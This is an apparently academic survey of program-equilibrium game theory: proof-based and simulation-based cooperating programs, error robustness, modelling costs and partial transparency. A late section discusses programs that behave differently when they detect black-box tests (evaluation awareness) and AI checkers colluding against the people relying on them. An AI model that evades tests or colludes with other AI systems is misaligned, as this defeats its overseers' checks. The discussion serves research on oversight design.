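Purification works only if the shocks stay private. If the inspector could read the supplier's shock, or run a copy of the supplier that included it, the inspector would check exactly when the supplier was about to cheat. The supplier would get 0 whatever it did, instead of an average of 0.5. To stay unpredictable, the supplier would need a source of randomness that the inspector could not copy.

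Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study how randomness that a simulator may be unable to predict affects trust between AI agents. One player, Alice, can give up some of her payoff to simulate a program that acts for the other player, Bob. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the action the program will take, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probability of each action. If the program plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, pure-strategy simulation lets Alice win every time, but mixed-strategy simulation gives her no advantage.

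In the trust game, Alice can walk out, which gives both players 0, or trust Bob's program. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each gets 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Without simulation, the program would defect, so Alice walks out.

Suppose simulating Bob's program reveals its action but lowers Alice's payoff by 2. In equilibrium, Bob submits a defecting program 2 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates 80 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts him without checking. Alice then earns 17.6 on average and Bob earns 20. Bob has to defect occasionally, because otherwise Alice would stop simulating.

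With mixed-strategy simulation, this cooperation breaks down. Bob can submit a program that cooperates only 83.3 per cent of the time (100/120), the lowest rate at which trusting it is no worse for Alice than walking out. After simulating, she may as well trust the program, but her expected gain from doing so is 0, which leaves her down the 2 points she spent on the simulation. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk out. Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in games where the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting.

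Mixed-strategy simulation can help if Alice can partially trust Bob's program and the program cannot observe how much she trusts it. Suppose partial trust gives each player 10 if the program cooperates, but if it defects, Alice loses only 25 and Bob gains 25. Bob's program must now cooperate at least 88.2 per cent of the time (75/85), or Alice will switch from full trust to partial trust. At that rate, full trust gives her an average of 5.9, which is more than the cost of the simulation.

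In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits this program 92 per cent of the time and otherwise submits one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. She earns about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, so both do better than if she walked out. But walking out is still an equilibrium, because mixed-strategy simulation never eliminates an equilibrium of the original game. If Bob always submits the same program, Alice already knows its probabilities, so simulating it would reduce her payoff and she would learn nothing new.

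## Which code-reading programs cooperate robustly?

In a program game, the players' programs read each other's exact code before they act. Cooperation can still break down if someone rewrites a program without changing what it does, a player submits the wrong program by mistake, or analysing the other program slightly lowers a player's payoff. The main designs differ in which of these problems they withstand.

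### The folk theorem and its fragile programs

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, which Cooper and colleagues restate. Programs can achieve a set of payoffs in equilibrium exactly when the players could produce those payoffs with independently chosen strategies and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. Mutual cooperation meets these conditions, but so does an outcome where one player always cooperates and gets 1, while the other cooperates a third of the time and gets about 4.33.

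The equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof all work like CliqueBot. Each program compares the other programs' texts with the prescribed ones, plays its part if they match, and otherwise punishes the player whose text differs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the Prisoner's Dilemma version back to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988).

Mutual CliqueBot has a margin of 2, but the two programs cooperate only if their texts are identical. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that changing even a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, makes two copies defect. A C++ version and a Python version would also defect against each other.

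CliqueBot's wide margin and its fragility both come from punishing every change to the other program, including harmless ones. If a program instead treated any harmless rewrite of its partner like the original, the partner could switch to the rewrite without lowering its payoff, so the equilibrium would not be strict. It would then have no margin to protect it against mistakes and small reductions in payoff.

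### Cooperation by proof

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it. It usually looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can express facts about what programs do. Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, the proof is short. Against DefectBot, which always defects, no such proof exists as long as the axioms are consistent, so FairBot defects. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it never receives the payoff of 0.

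Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw face this question got it wrong at first. The programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

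Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true.
2. Step 1 follows from FairBot's code, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove P.
4. FairBot finds a proof of P and cooperates.

A player facing FairBot gets 3 points if its program provably cooperates and at most 1 otherwise, so it is an equilibrium for both players to submit FairBot. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it still holds if they have different comments or are written in different programming languages.

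FairBot cannot be written as a program in this form, because no program can determine in every case whether a statement has a proof. DupocBot avoids this problem by checking only proofs of up to k characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose a proof system can prove, for every k, that if P(k) has a proof within f(k) characters, then P(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the system can also prove P(k) for every k above some threshold. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate if their proof limits are large enough, and defect if the limits are too small for any proof to fit.

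Critch's result also applies to any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation within a limit that grows with the length of the other's code. The two programs can have different limits, provided both are large enough.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, wrote the bounded theory in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They also identified a kind of cooperation that DupocBot may miss. For example, a program might defect if it finds a proof that its opponent is one particular program, and otherwise cooperate. Its search fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. To confirm this, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If none does, DupocBot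 defects against a program that cooperates with it.

Opaque programs are a more practical obstacle. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the other program is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible. FairBot would then defect even if the network was certain to cooperate.

### Cooperation by simulation

Running the other program requires no proofs. Two programs that always began by simulating each other would never finish, so the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. (Here ε is a probability, not the payoff shortfall in an ε-equilibrium.)

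When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each level ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain eventually stops with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates and the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

Each run leads to 1 − ε further runs on average, those lead to another (1 − ε)², and so on, for a total of (1 − ε)/ε. Each player's program therefore starts an average of 9 simulations when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01. The method depends only on the other program's actions, so it works with a neural network as well as with a short script, as long as there is enough compute to run the network many times.

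A larger ε means fewer simulations but makes the program easier to exploit. DefectBot earns 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε, which is more than 3 if ε is above 1/2. But a program that defects only some of the time sets a stricter limit. If it defects with probability q in every run, the ε-grounded FairBot defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and the deviating player's average payoff is

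3 + q(2 − 3(1 − ε)) − (1 − ε)q².

When q is small, the last term is negligible, so the deviation is profitable if 3(1 − ε) is less than 2. To deter every deviation, ε must therefore be at most 1/3. At ε = 0.4, a program that defects one time in six earns about 3.017, while DefectBot earns 2.6. The occasional defector does better because its partner is usually cooperating when it defects, which gains it 2 points, whereas DefectBot's partner often defects too, and defection then gains only 1. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a limit of 2/3, but it uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. With that payoff, defection gains 1 point whether the partner cooperates or defects, and the two calculations agree.

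*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) compares the program to tit-for-tat, with a simulation replacing the previous round and 1 − ε replacing the discount factor. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection gains 2 points and loses 3 in the next round, so the discount factor must be at least 2/3 to deter it. This matches the limit of 1/3 on ε.

The program also resembles tit-for-tat in copying mistakes. Suppose every run, simulated or real, has a probability δ of flipping the program's action. If y is the probability that an ε-grounded FairBot defects against another one, then y = δ + (1 − 2δ)(1 − ε)y. The table gives the results for δ = 0.01.

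| ε | Average simulations per player | Average payoff against DefectBot without errors | Probability of defecting with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 8.5% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 33.6% |

With ε = 0.01, the errors lower each player's average payoff from 3 to about 2.55. Two CliqueBots with the same error rate get about 2.99, because they don't run a chain of simulations in which errors can build up.

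Simulation deters defection only if a program cannot tell whether it is being simulated. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers agents that watch a simulation of their interaction and then play the actual game. The real agents know that their actions cannot influence what the other has already seen, so both defect, whatever happened in the simulation. The proposed solution is to let the simulated agents watch simulations too, so that an agent that sees one cannot conclude that it is real.

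Time limits can also prevent cooperation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that copies its opponent's simulated action but defects if the simulation takes longer than a second. This program can time out and defect against an ε-grounded FairBot that would have cooperated. At ε = 0.01, a chain between two ε-grounded FairBots exceeds 100 simulations about 36 per cent of the time, compared with about once in 40,000 encounters at ε = 0.1.

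The same post considers a shortcut that avoids long chains. A program could simulate its opponent playing against CooperateBot, and cooperate if the opponent cooperates in that simulation. But an opponent that reads code can recognise CooperateBot, cooperate with it, and defect against the program that ran the test.

### More than two players

Simulation becomes harder with several opponents. If each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, which is more than one when ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues show that the simulations then all finish with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11 per cent for ε = 0.1.

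Simulating one opponent at random avoids this problem, and in some games it is enough. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can respond to any defection it sees by defecting, which hurts everyone. In other games, the punishment has to fall on the right player. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Players Two and Three can each either add 3 points to everyone's payoff or take 8 points for themselves, while Player One can only transfer 3 points from one of them to the other. If Player One simulates Player Two and sees a defection, it can't tell whether Player Two defected first or was punishing Player Three.

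Their solution assumes that all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It simulates every program in each of those rounds by removing numbers from the start of the sequence. All the programs agree on the round, and no simulation runs in a later round than the program that started it, so the process ends with probability 1.

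If ε is small enough, programs with this design can achieve any payoffs that the players could produce with coordinated strategies and that give each player more than the others could hold it to. The programs must store the results of their simulations, because repeating the same ones can make the expected running time infinite. With storage, the expected running time grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the rule for responding to past rounds is fast to compute.

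Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 14 and the other two get nothing, unless both of those two hire a lawyer, in which case all three get 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time, using a random number that stays the same throughout each of the other two pirates' chains of simulations. Each of those two detects the defection at most three-quarters of the time, independently of the other. If both hire a lawyer whenever they detect it, they act together only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66, so the first pirate gains by defecting in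 either case.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of programs that only simulate one another can guarantee full cooperation in this game, as long as a program cannot punish others by never halting. Programs that compare texts can guarantee it, because when one program's text is changed, both others detect the change and hire lawyers together. Tolerating rewrites therefore rules out some equilibria in games like this one. This restriction disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the game with Players One, Two and Three. In that game, cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

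### Do different designs cooperate with each other?

Agents from different developers may read code in different ways. Oesterheld's 2022 note examines whether programs of different designs cooperate with each other. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the other designs. FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Because the ε-grounded FairBot either copies FairBot's action or simply cooperates, a proof that FairBot cooperates also proves that the ε-grounded FairBot does, so Löb's theorem applies as it does to two FairBots.

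The note also covers a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot both cooperate with it. With a temptation payoff of 5, any pair of these three programs is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

All three of these programs also cooperate with CooperateBot, although defecting against it would earn 5 instead of 3. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes PrudentBot as an attempt to improve on FairBot. PrudentBot is meant to be unexploitable and to cooperate with itself and FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. It cooperates only if it finds one proof that the other program cooperates with it and another that the other program defects against DefectBot.

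PrudentBot's second requirement is that its partner defect against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. If PrudentBot requires defection with certainty, it defects against the ε-grounded FairBot, however small ε is. At ε = 0.1, PrudentBot averages 1.4 points and its partner 0.9, although both could have had 3. Oesterheld avoids this by relaxing the requirement to defection with probability at least θ. Cooperation then requires θ ≤ 1 − ε, so θ = 0.9 works for any ε up to 0.1.

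PrudentBot is harder to adapt to bounded proofs than FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof fails. To prove that this search must fail, PrudentBot has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. According to Duclaux and colleagues, when proof length is limited, the open question is whether a proof that a search fails can be as short as the search's own limit. It is therefore uncertain whether the compatibility results for PrudentBot hold for real programs.

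Some designs that look cooperative fail to reach mutual cooperation when paired. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's default, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when the two meet with equal proof limits, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for payoffs of 5 and 0 respectively.

The proof uses the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. The swap also turns any proof that one program is searching for into a proof of the same length that the other is searching for, so their searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, yet CupodBot would defect. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action.

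### Mistakes in a small library of programs

FairBot can fail when the other program's code includes a chance of error. If the code has a 1 per cent chance of defecting by accident, no proof exists that the program will cooperate, so FairBot defects. If the error instead comes from outside the code, such as a fault in transmitting the action, the proof still works between two FairBots, and each defects only when its own transmission fails.

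Players might also submit the wrong program. For example, suppose they choose from CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, with unlimited proof search. The table gives the row player's payoff.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

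Mutual FairBot is an equilibrium, but it is not trembling-hand perfect, because PrudentBot weakly dominates FairBot. PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and equally well against the other three programs, so it is the better choice if there is any chance that the other player submits CooperateBot by mistake.

PrudentBot also weakly dominates DefectBot, so mutual DefectBot is not a perfect equilibrium either. Unlike mutual defection in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, it is not a strict equilibrium, because a player facing DefectBot still gets 1 after switching to FairBot or PrudentBot, which can cooperate with other programs. The only perfect equilibrium in this library is mutual PrudentBot, which gives each player 3.

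Whether mutual FairBot is a perfect equilibrium depends on which programs are in the library. Without CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot always earn the same, so mutual FairBot is perfect. It is also perfect if the library includes both CooperateBot and the program that tests how its opponent treats CooperateBot. The testing program cooperates with FairBot but defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, so FairBot earns 3 against it and PrudentBot earns 1. FairBot is therefore a best response to a partner that means to submit FairBot, provided the partner mistakenly submits the testing program at least as often as CooperateBot.

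If players can submit any program, no program weakly dominates another. For every program X, some program cooperates with the exact text of X and defects against everything else. Against that program, X earns at least 3 and any other program earns at most 1. Weak dominance therefore cannot rule out FairBot, or even DefectBot. Whether a program is a good choice depends on which wrong programs the other player is likely to submit.

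Experiments with larger libraries suggest that the library may affect which program players choose more than whether they cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria of a library of eight programs, including DupocBot but not PrudentBot, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found fully cooperative, partly cooperative and fully defecting equilibria. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

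They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population sampled from the eight-program library reached full cooperation, as did 97.5 per cent of those sampled from a library of ten. The outcomes of two pairings in the eight-program library depend on the unsolved question about proof length. When they assumed the opposite answer to that question, 95.9 per cent of the populations from that library still reached full cooperation.

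In most of these populations, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and another cooperative program, since all three earned the same against one another. When only these programs are present, the payoffs don't keep DupocBot's share fixed. If DupocBot disappeared and only CooperateBot remained, DefectBot could invade.

### A small cost of modelling

The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues did not penalise programs for analysing another program, and even a tiny penalty removes the FairBot equilibrium. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Scott Garrabrant subtracts c from a program's payoff for every level of reasoning about proofs that it uses. CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing, FairBot loses c, and PrudentBot loses 2c because it has to reason about what other programs can prove.

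The best response to FairBot is now CooperateBot, which gets the same 3 points without the penalty. The best response to both CooperateBot and DefectBot is DefectBot. When c is small, the best response to PrudentBot is FairBot, which has the lowest penalty of the programs that PrudentBot cooperates with. So if the players choose among these four programs without randomising, the only equilibrium is for both to submit DefectBot. Garrabrant believes that the same holds for all programs of this proof-based kind, but he hasn't proved it.

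Mutual FairBot is still an approximate equilibrium, because a player gains only c by switching to CooperateBot. The switch doesn't hurt the partner, which still gets 3 points. The danger is that enough players will eventually switch to make exploiting them worthwhile.

The ε-grounded FairBot has the same weakness if running simulations lowers a program's payoff at all, since CooperateBot gets 3 points against it without simulating anything. CliqueBot is safer because its margin keeps mutual CliqueBot an equilibrium as long as comparing the texts lowers a program's payoff by less than 2 points.

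Garrabrant found that cooperation can survive the cost of modelling if players randomise over CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. With the payoffs in the table above, the probabilities follow from two conditions:

- CooperateBot saves c compared with FairBot but loses 3 points whenever it meets PrudentBot. The two programs earn the same if PrudentBot's probability is c/3.
- PrudentBot costs c more than FairBot but gains 2 points whenever it meets CooperateBot. These two earn the same if CooperateBot's probability is c/2.

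If c is 0.06, players submit PrudentBot 2 per cent of the time, CooperateBot 3 per cent and FairBot 95 per cent. Each player averages 2.94 points after deductions, while a player who switched to DefectBot would get only 1.12. With Garrabrant's own payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are c/2 for PrudentBot and c for CooperateBot. He also argues that no other proof-based program could do better against this mixture. A better program would have to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot while losing only c points, and he shows that one level of reasoning is not enough for that.

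The equilibrium requires players to be indifferent between the programs. Unlike in the belief-free equilibria of repeated games, this indifference holds only at these exact probabilities, because the programs have different costs and earn different payoffs against particular opponents. By Harsanyi's theorem, small private differences in cost would therefore barely change how often players submit each program.

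When Garrabrant simulated populations in which more successful programs spread, small disturbances grew slowly and moved the population away from this equilibrium. If the programs' penalties were small, almost all starting mixtures settled into a cycle. FairBot made up nearly the whole population most of the time. CooperateBot then slowly became more common because its penalty was smaller, PrudentBot spread by exploiting it, and FairBot replaced PrudentBot once there was little left to exploit. DefectBot remained rare. However, a population that started with almost only DefectBot would have stayed that way, because the few programs able to cooperate would meet too seldom to make up for their penalties. Garrabrant calls the post a first draft that needs careful checking, and the evidence for the cycle comes from simulation, not proof.

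## How much verification error can cooperation between programs stand?

CliqueBot cooperates only with its own copy, so it has to know the other program's exact text. In practice, an agent may have only an imperfect test of whether the other program is the one it expects. The test can raise a false alarm by mistaking a faithful copy for a different program, or miss a deviation by mistaking a different program for a copy. Cooperation can withstand a lot of random error, but much less if a player can pick a program that the test tends to miss.

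### A CliqueBot that sometimes misreads

Suppose each CliqueBot tests the other program once, then cooperates if the test reports a match and defects otherwise. The test raises a false alarm with probability a and misses a deviation with probability b, and the two players' tests err independently.

If both players submit CliqueBot, a false alarm turns cooperation into defection, just like the random flips in the earlier CliqueBot example. Each player's average payoff therefore has the same form:

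3(1 − a)² + 5a(1 − a) + a² = 3 − a − a².

A player who submits DefectBot instead gets 5 if the CliqueBot misses the deviation and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4b. No other deviating program does better if the test misses it equally often, because defecting is better whatever the CliqueBot does. Mutual CliqueBot is therefore an equilibrium when

4b ≤ 2 − a − a².

If both error rates equal r, this becomes r² + 5r ≤ 2, which holds for error rates up to about 37 per cent.

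| Both error rates | Two CliqueBots, each | DefectBot against CliqueBot | Margin over DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 2.99 | 1.04 | 1.95 |
| 10% | 2.89 | 1.40 | 1.49 |
| 20% | 2.76 | 1.80 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 2.61 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 37% | 2.49 | 2.48 | 0.01 |

Missed deviations undermine the equilibrium more than false alarms do. If there are no false alarms, the test can miss up to half of deviations before the equilibrium fails. The equilibrium holds at any false-alarm rate below 100 per cent if the test misses no deviations, although the players earn less. A player who can adjust the test may therefore benefit from making it stricter. For example, mutual CliqueBot is not an equilibrium with 10 per cent false alarms and 50 per cent missed deviations, but it becomes one if a stricter setting changes both rates to 30 per cent.

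The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the two tests always raise false alarms together, the players average 3 − 2a, and the limit for equal error rates falls from 37 to 33 per cent. It falls because a double false alarm gives the two players only 2 points between them, while a single one gives them 5.

Some cooperation is possible at error rates above 37 per cent. Suppose both error rates are 40 per cent and each program cooperates after only half of the matches its test reports. Two such programs average 1.81 points each, while DefectBot would average 1.80 against one of them. Cooperating less often helps because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so there is less to gain by defecting against a program that rarely cooperates. By cooperating ever more rarely, programs can sustain some cooperation up to an error rate of 3/7,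 or about 43 per cent, where the benefit of cooperation vanishes.

### How likely the other player must be to submit CliqueBot

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so each player has to judge which program the other will submit. Suppose the other player submits CliqueBot with probability p and DefectBot otherwise. Against DefectBot, CliqueBot gets 0 if it misses the deviation and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 1 − b. The two choices then have these average payoffs:

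- CliqueBot: p(3 − a − a²) + (1 − p)(1 − b)
- DefectBot: p(1 + 4b) + (1 − p)

CliqueBot is at least as good when p ≥ b/(2 − a − a² − 3b). If both error rates are 10 per cent, p must be at least about 6 per cent. This threshold rises to 17 per cent when both error rates are 20 per cent, 42 per cent when they are 30 per cent, and 97 per cent when they are 37 per cent.

With a perfect test, CliqueBot does as well against DefectBot as DefectBot itself does, so any chance of meeting a copy is reason enough to submit it. If the test sometimes misses deviations, CliqueBot loses points to DefectBot, and mutual DefectBot becomes a strict equilibrium with a margin of b points, where b is the probability of missing a deviation. But at an error rate of 10 per cent, that margin is only 0.1 points, compared with 1.49 for mutual CliqueBot.

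The figure of 6 per cent is based on DefectBot being the only alternative. The other player could instead submit a program that cooperates only with one particular always-defecting program, as in the earlier calculation of CliqueBot's margin. If that program identifies the chosen defector without error, a player with a 10 per cent error rate needs to be about 73 per cent confident of meeting CliqueBot, up from 67 per cent with a perfect test.

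### Errors that a player can choose

If errors are random and independent, a program can reduce them by repeating the test and taking the majority result. With three tests at 40 per cent error, the majority is wrong about 35 per cent of the time, which is just low enough for mutual CliqueBot to be an equilibrium. With five tests at 10 per cent error, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

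Repetition doesn't help against a disguise that works every time. Suppose there are 1,000 always-defecting programs, and the test always catches 999 of them but misses the last one 60 per cent of the time, for an average miss rate of 0.06 per cent. A player who knows about the last program will submit it and average 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4 points, more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. So b in the equilibrium condition must be the miss rate for the best-disguised deviation that a player can find.

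A developer who measures a test's accuracy on a sample of ordinary programs may learn very little about this rate. Average accuracy is the right measure only if deviations come from accidents or from players who don't know which programs the test misses.

A program can also be hard to detect because it seldom defects. Suppose there are no false alarms, and a deviating program defects with probability q. If the CliqueBot misses it with probability b, the deviating player averages 3b + q(1 + b) points. For a program that defects 1 per cent of the time, this is just under the 3 points from mutual cooperation if the test catches it 1 per cent of the time, but just over 3 if the test catches it 0.5 per cent of the time. For small q, deterrence requires the chance of detection to be at least about two-thirds of the chance of defection, so a test can miss nearly all the programs that rarely defect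 and still deter them.

### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux and colleagues describe the information between full and zero knowledge of the other program in a more general way, which they call partial transparency. Each program receives a belief, meaning a list of the programs that the other player could have submitted, with a probability for each. The belief depends on the program actually submitted but need not reveal which one it is. It might come from querying a model without seeing its weights, or from knowing only that two agents belong to the same model family. (In earlier work by Oesterheld and others, programs instead saw a single score of how similar they were.)

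In this model, a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it submits, any belief that program receives and any action, it could have submitted another program that takes that action and gives the opponent exactly the same belief. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes of the program game are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

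Suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. One player can replace its program with another that defects and looks the same to the opponent. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates. The player who switched now gets 5 instead of 3, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. Conversely, two programs that always play an equilibrium of the original game also form an equilibrium of the program game, whatever the programs can observe about each other.

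The argument requires only one suitable replacement, so a single undetectable defector is enough to undo a particular cooperative equilibrium. The noisy CliqueBot gives the same result. If the test reports a match equally often for a copy and for a disguised defector, then b = 1 − a, and two CliqueBots are in equilibrium only if a = 1, which makes them always defect.

Duclaux and colleagues apply the theorem to black-box testing, in which an examiner sees how a program behaves on some test inputs but not how it works. A player can then change the program's behaviour on every other input without being detected. Tests deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction. The problem of AI systems making this distinction is called evaluation awareness.

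### An experiment with partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues studied the range between full information and none with the same eight-program library and payoffs as in their full-information simulations. They adapted each program to act on a belief about which program it faces, using a threshold they call its caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates if its belief assigns a total probability of at least 0.8 to programs it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them.

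The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the real opponent. In one version, programs are similar if they take the same actions against most of the library, and in the other, if their source code has a similar structure. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that one random draw from the belief would remove on average. It is 0 when the belief carries no information and 1 when the belief identifies the opponent with certainty. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.44 bits.

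Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria in transparency steps of 0.01. At a caution of 0.8, with beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 leads to mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every population they simulated reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
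|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt because a program switches its action only when the probability in its belief crosses the threshold. At a caution of 1, cooperation needs full transparency, because any less informative belief gives some probability to DefectBot. Below the thresholds, the simulated populations settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of transparency, where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

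Lower caution allows cooperation with less information, but it removes DupocBot's protection against exploitation. The adapted DupocBot can prove that each program it counts towards the threshold would cooperate with it, but its real opponent may be a program it didn't count.

These thresholds apply to programs that take their beliefs at face value. At any transparency above 0, the actual opponent has the highest probability in each belief, because every program resembles itself most. A program that looked for the highest probability could therefore identify its opponent exactly, even at a transparency of 0.01. The experiment measures how much information a cautious rule needs, and a cleverer rule might need much less.

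The thresholds may also depend on the library. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with other libraries only at full transparency. Adding a program spreads each belief over more candidates and changes the behavioural distances, which count the opponents two programs treat differently.

The results also depend on the unproved assumption about proof length that determines two of the library's pairings. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also exist in separate ranges of low transparency.

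Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something a designer can control, because cooperation is not always desirable. If two AI systems are supposed to check each other's work, their cooperation may be collusion against the people relying on them. The experiment suggests that restricting what the systems know about each other could prevent this, but it doesn't identify a safe level of transparency, since the threshold ranges from 0.07 to 1 depending on how cautious the programs are.

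### Slight noise and the value of moving first

In a well-known result from economics, even a tiny observation error has drastic consequences. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considered a leader who moves first and a follower who sees the leader's move. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, give a version with two firms choosing how much to produce. The leader's payoff is listed first.

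| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader produces a moderate amount** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better by 1 point with moderate production whatever the follower does, so both produce a moderate amount and get 1 each. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader can produce a lot. The follower then does best by producing little, so the leader gets 2.

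Now suppose that the follower sees the wrong choice 1 per cent of the time. A follower that is certain the leader will produce a lot must attribute any sign of moderate production to an observation error, so it still produces little. But then the leader can switch to moderate production and get 3. The original plan is therefore not an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium in pure strategies is for both to produce a moderate amount. The same argument applies at any positive error rate, so in pure strategies the leader keeps its advantage only if observation is free of error.

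Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. In one mixed equilibrium, the leader produces a lot 99 per cent of the time. The follower cannot tell whether a sign of moderate production is an error or a real choice, since each happens about 1 per cent of the time. The follower produces little after about 49 per cent of such signs, which makes the leader indifferent between the two choices. The leader averages 1.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996), Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger found that with more players, small noise still leaves an equilibrium close to at least one of the outcomes of perfect observation, except in games with coincidences in their payoffs.

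Mistakes by the leader can also restore its advantage, a result Oechssler and Schlag attribute to a 1996 paper by Adolph. Suppose the leader intends to produce a lot but produces a moderate amount by mistake 2 per cent of the time, and the follower misreads the leader's choice 1 per cent of the time. When the follower sees moderate production, it is then right about two-thirds of the time, so it should act on what it sees. The leader therefore has a reason to keep producing a lot, and neither firm needs to randomise.

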